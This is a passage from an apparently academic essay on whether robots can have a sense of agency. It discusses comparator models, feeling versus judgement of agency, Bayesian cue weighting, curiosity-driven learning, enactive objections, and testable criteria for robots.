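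Another limit is that the −3 goes to a program that looks for moving objects, and nothing else in the robot can use the fact that the head caused the other 10 pixels of motion. This is also why the reply does not refute step 3 of the argument. The causal information is in the model, and a match shows only that the model was right this time.

Ownership is harder to settle. A forward model has no label for "my" command, because it receives commands only from its own controller. A robot working alone arguably doesn't need one, just as a person's eyes show the world from that person's position without marking the position as theirs. But a robot that shares a task, and has to work out whether it or its partner knocked over the box, needs to represent both as possible causes.

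Finally, the reply covers only predictions that start from a command. In most robots, the filter's control input is a measurement of motion, so the filter models how movement changes the robot's position but not what the robot's commands do.

### Registering an action and judging who did it

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, split the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency registers automatically, and without concepts, whether one is the agent. The judgement of agency is a belief about who did something, and it also draws on background knowledge, such as having been the only person in the room. On this account, the judgement usually builds on the feeling but can depart from it. Some patients with anarchic hand syndrome, whose hand grasps things against their will, know that the hand is theirs but insist that the movement doesn't feel like their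 own.

Theorists disagree about which level of the sense of agency, the feeling or the judgement, a comparator can explain. Bayne and Pacherie (2007), in *Narrators and comparators*, hold that comparators explain the feeling, while a person's story about themselves helps to explain the judgement. In earlier work, the philosopher Glenn Carruthers also argued that a version of the comparator model explains the feeling well. Synofzik and colleagues think that it explains neither completely.

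Their best evidence is an experiment in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When participants heard instructions announcing each movement, they reported a high degree of agency over the other person's hands. They had sent no motor command, so there was probably no efference copy from which to make a detailed prediction. A comparator is therefore not always necessary. Christensen and Grünbaum's participants, by contrast, almost never claimed movements that a machine had made for them. The two results are compatible if seeing hands in the right place and knowing in advance what they will do can outweigh the lack of a motor command.

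Synofzik and colleagues describe the feeling of agency, despite its name, in functional terms, as something a system registers. They point out that crickets distinguish their own sounds from other sounds, although they probably have no concepts. A collision detector that isn't triggered by the robot arm's own movement but responds when someone pushes the arm seems to do something comparable.

This suggests a way to settle part of the dispute with Zaadnoordijk and colleagues. If "my action caused this event" is a belief, it describes the judgement of agency well, and their argument shows that a match cannot produce it. But if a cricket can register its own song without such a belief, the belief is too strict a requirement for the feeling of agency. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues would not accept this division, because they mean their argument to cover the feeling as well. The disagreement is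 then whether registering the difference between one's own effects and others is enough for a feeling of agency. Many people are reluctant to say it is, because a speakerphone can do the same.

### Weighing several cues

Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain combines many cues about who caused an action and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Some cues come before the action, such as the efference copy, and others come after it, such as seeing the result or finding it pleasant. The brain usually relies most on predictions from the motor command because they are fast and precise. When these predictions are imprecise, as they may be in patients with delusions of control, it relies more on later cues.

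Robots already weigh cues in this way when they use a Kalman filter to combine predictions with measurements. But the filter estimates how the robot moved, whereas a judgement of agency concerns who or what moved it.

Whether a robot caused an event depends on what else could have caused it, as well as on how well the event matches the robot's prediction. Suppose a robot swings its arm and hears a crash exactly when its model predicts one. If the timing would fit 90% of the time when the arm caused the crash, and 10% of the time by coincidence when something else did, it favours the arm by 9 to 1. In an empty storeroom, where the arm is ten times as likely as anything else to cause a crash, the odds become 90 to 1. In a busy workshop, where other causes are 20 times as likely as the arm, the same match gives odds of 9 to 20, or a chance of about 31%. Legaspi and colleagues make the same point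 with a boy who fires a toy gun, misses, and sees the target fall. He will doubt that he did it if other children were shooting too, but he will take the credit if he was alone.

In *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019) turned this reasoning into a theory of the human case. Their model starts from the experiments in which people judge the time between a keypress and a tone. The tone comes 250 milliseconds after the press. The signals about the press and the tone reach the brain 6 and 15 milliseconds late on average, so they are 259 milliseconds apart. The person expects an effect to follow an action after 230. If the model decides that the press caused the tone, it closes the gap of 29 milliseconds by moving each event in proportion to its unreliability:

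shift of the press = 66² / (66² + 72² + 10²) × 29 ≈ 13 milliseconds later

Here 66 and 72 are the typical errors in sensing the press and the tone, and 10 is the expected variation in the delay. By the same rule, the tone seems to come about 16 milliseconds earlier, and the interval seems to shrink to about 230 milliseconds.

The model also explains why, when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes a finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seem further apart than when people time each on its own. In the model, the signal about the twitch arrives 83 milliseconds late, so the two signals are only 182 milliseconds apart. The model then moves them towards the expected 230 milliseconds, which lengthens the interval.

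Legaspi and Toyoizumi equate the feeling of agency with confidence that the action caused the outcome. This confidence is high when the timing fits, when the person already believed that the action has this effect, and when the signals are precise. The model does not require intention, and it predicts a sense of agency even for unintended actions if the signals are precise enough.

The agreement with experiments is a weaker test than it looks, because the researchers set the strength of the prior belief separately for each condition, at 0.9 for both voluntary presses and twitches and 0.1 for a click without movement. It is also unclear what the experiments measure. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes recent studies that cast doubt on whether the shortened interval depends on intention at all.

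A robot could compute the same confidence from the delays and errors of its own sensors, which would make it better at deciding whether it had caused the crash. Cue weighting is probably the easiest criterion in this section to meet with existing methods, but someone has to supply the possible causes and their probabilities, or the robot has to learn them.

### Goals, choice and effort

Comparators start working once a command exists, but deciding what to do also seems to affect the sense of agency. In *From action intentions to action effects*, Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014) review evidence that selecting an action affects the sense of control before the action occurs, regardless of how predictable the result is. According to Legaspi and colleagues, the sense of agency should be stronger for freely chosen actions than for instructed or forced ones, and weaker when intentions conflict.

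One suggestion is that software could measure how smoothly, or fluently, it selects an action by how concentrated its choice is. Suppose a program scores two actions at 2 and 0 and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, in which a higher "temperature" setting spreads the probability more evenly. At a temperature of 1, the better action gets a probability of 88%. At a temperature of 4 it gets 62%, so the selection is less fluent. However, a robot with only one possible action would select it with a probability of 100% and count as perfectly fluent although it has no choice, so a sensible criterion would also count the alternatives.

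A robot arm following a programmed path has neither alternatives nor a goal of its own. Prescott and colleagues call an entity autonomous to the extent that its actions come from within, and they think robots are beginning to meet the core requirements. Such robots can tell self from other and have values that guide their choice of action. These values may be built in or learned through reward, so on this view a robot can still qualify if an engineer supplied its values.

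How demanding the goal condition should be depends on which kind of agency one starts from. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers usually take deliberate human action as their model, which makes it hard to describe simpler forms of agency in positive terms, and she considers what minimal conditions those forms must meet. Few animals would have goals if only plans that a system can reflect on counted, whereas even a thermostat would have one if holding a temperature were enough. Either way, having goals is not sufficient for a sense of agency. An anarchic hand can turn a doorknob competently while its owner experiences the movement as foreign.

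*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) adds effort to the criteria. It describes the sense of agency as the experience of gradually overcoming prediction errors, as when someone keeps their balance on loose rocks. Suppose one robot's errors during a movement are 5, 3, 1 and 0, while another's are 0 throughout. A pure comparator account favours the second robot, but on this account only the first has overcome anything. SCRATCHbot's whisker filter and Shibata and Schaal's robot eye both reduced their errors in this way within minutes, so falling error is an easy functional condition to meet. The paper links falling error to the experience of effort but does not show that one comes with the other.

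### Knowledge that the robot has gained for itself

*Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* identifies exploration, an internal representation of the body, and prediction as the foundations of a robot's model of its own effects, and argues that they should develop through the robot's own experience. For exploration, it recommends artificial curiosity, which makes a robot practise wherever it is learning fastest.

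Suppose a robot arm can practise three goals. In the last hour, its error fell from 10 to 9 on the first and from 8 to 4 on the second, but stayed at 9 on the third, which involves an unpredictable flickering screen. The robot picks the second goal because its error fell the most there. Choosing this way, it avoids both what it already does well and what it can never learn. The review describes a real arm with a camera that chose among goals in this way, although the researchers had listed the goals for it.

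Curiosity also fixes a weakness in the review's measure, which treats smaller prediction errors as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. A robot could score very well by moving only the one joint it had mastered. A curious robot would move on to other joints and accept larger errors for a while.

The review also proposes a "self-manifold", the range of combinations of movement and sensation that a robot treats as its own. Its boundary depends on how much prediction error the robot tolerates, and it can move as the body grows or the robot learns a skill. Ego-Foresight's network did something like this when it began to predict the motion of the hammer the robot had picked up. But the review leaves important details open, such as which senses to include and how to handle timing.

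All of this is functional, although the review describes the sense of agency itself as subjective.

### Accounts that reject the comparison

Enactive philosophers, who explain the mind through a living body's engagement with its surroundings, think the comparator theory is wrong to treat the sense of agency as the result of a check, as if people had to find out whether their actions were their own. They also object that if the right comparison were enough to produce an experience of agency, thermostats and simple robots would have one.

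Their alternative begins with a network of skills and habits that support one another and fade without use. A person feels in control while these skills fit the situation, and notices a loss of control when they stop fitting, for example because a basketball has gone flat. The sensation need not exactly match a prediction, as long as the action keeps working.

The enactive account and the comparator theory make different predictions about someone who repeats a simple task for a long time. The comparator theory predicts a stronger sense of agency, because the match between predicted and actual feedback improves. The enactive account predicts a weaker sense of exerting control, because a smooth routine needs few corrections. These predictions could both hold if a comparator produces the sense of being in control and another mechanism produces the sense of effort.

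One enactive definition of a minimal agent sets three conditions. The system must separate itself from its surroundings through its own activity. It must sometimes be the source of its interaction with the world. It must also regulate that interaction according to norms that follow from what it needs to continue existing.

A command-based system that passes the pushed-robot test at least detects whether the robot is the source of a movement. Robots do much worse on the other conditions. A bacterium has to keep regulating its chemistry to stay intact, but a rover stays intact when it stops driving. A high slip value counts as bad for the mission because operators set a limit, and the rover's software would enforce a harmful limit in the same way.

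A robot would come closer to meeting these criteria if it had to find its own power and repair itself, and if it lost skills it didn't practise. An engineer could check all of this without asking what the robot feels. Critics can reply that maintaining itself has no obvious connection with knowing what it has caused, since a robot might repair itself and still be unable to tell its own noise from another robot's.

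### Which demands concern experience

Most of these criteria have a part that an engineer can test and a part that concerns experience. The table gives a possible test for each.

| Demand | Test on a robot | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal content | Cut the link between action and effect, and see whether the robot investigates | Whether it feels like the author |
| Feeling of agency | Look for an internal state that differs between driving and being pushed | Whether that state feels like anything |
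| Judgement of agency | Change who else is in the room, and see whether the verdict changes | Little, if a judgement is only a belief |
| Goals and choice | Block the usual action, and see whether the robot finds another way to the same result | What choosing is like |
| Effort | See whether prediction errors fall during a movement | Whether the robot experiences difficulty |
| Enactive self-maintenance | See whether the robot's organisation depends on its own activity | Nothing, according to some enactive philosophers |

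A robot could pass such a test without being a model of how people do the same thing. In *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self*, Forch and Hamker (2021) argue that building a minimal self and understanding the human one are different tasks. They say a model explains the human case only if it has the same goal as the human system, reaches it by the same procedure, and works under the same conditions.

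SCRATCHbot's filter and Kilteni's participants both learned to discount a touch that reliably followed a command, and the goal may well be the same. But the filter uses the least-mean-squares rule on five signals, while nobody knows exactly which procedure the brain uses. A single whisker repeating a recorded rhythm is also a much simpler case than a person's hand. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that the brain works like the filter.

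Forch and Hamker also warn that a robot provides no critical test of a theory if researchers examine only the behaviour they built into it. They would prefer to give robots general tasks and see whether something like the weakening of self-caused sensations develops because it is useful. Most noise removers fail this standard because engineers wrote the subtraction into them. The network that steadies the G1's hand comes closer, because its training rewarded a steady hand and did not require it to predict the robot's own steps. An experiment showing that the network had learned to predict them anyway would support the idea that such predictions help a moving body, but not the idea that human brains make them in the same way.
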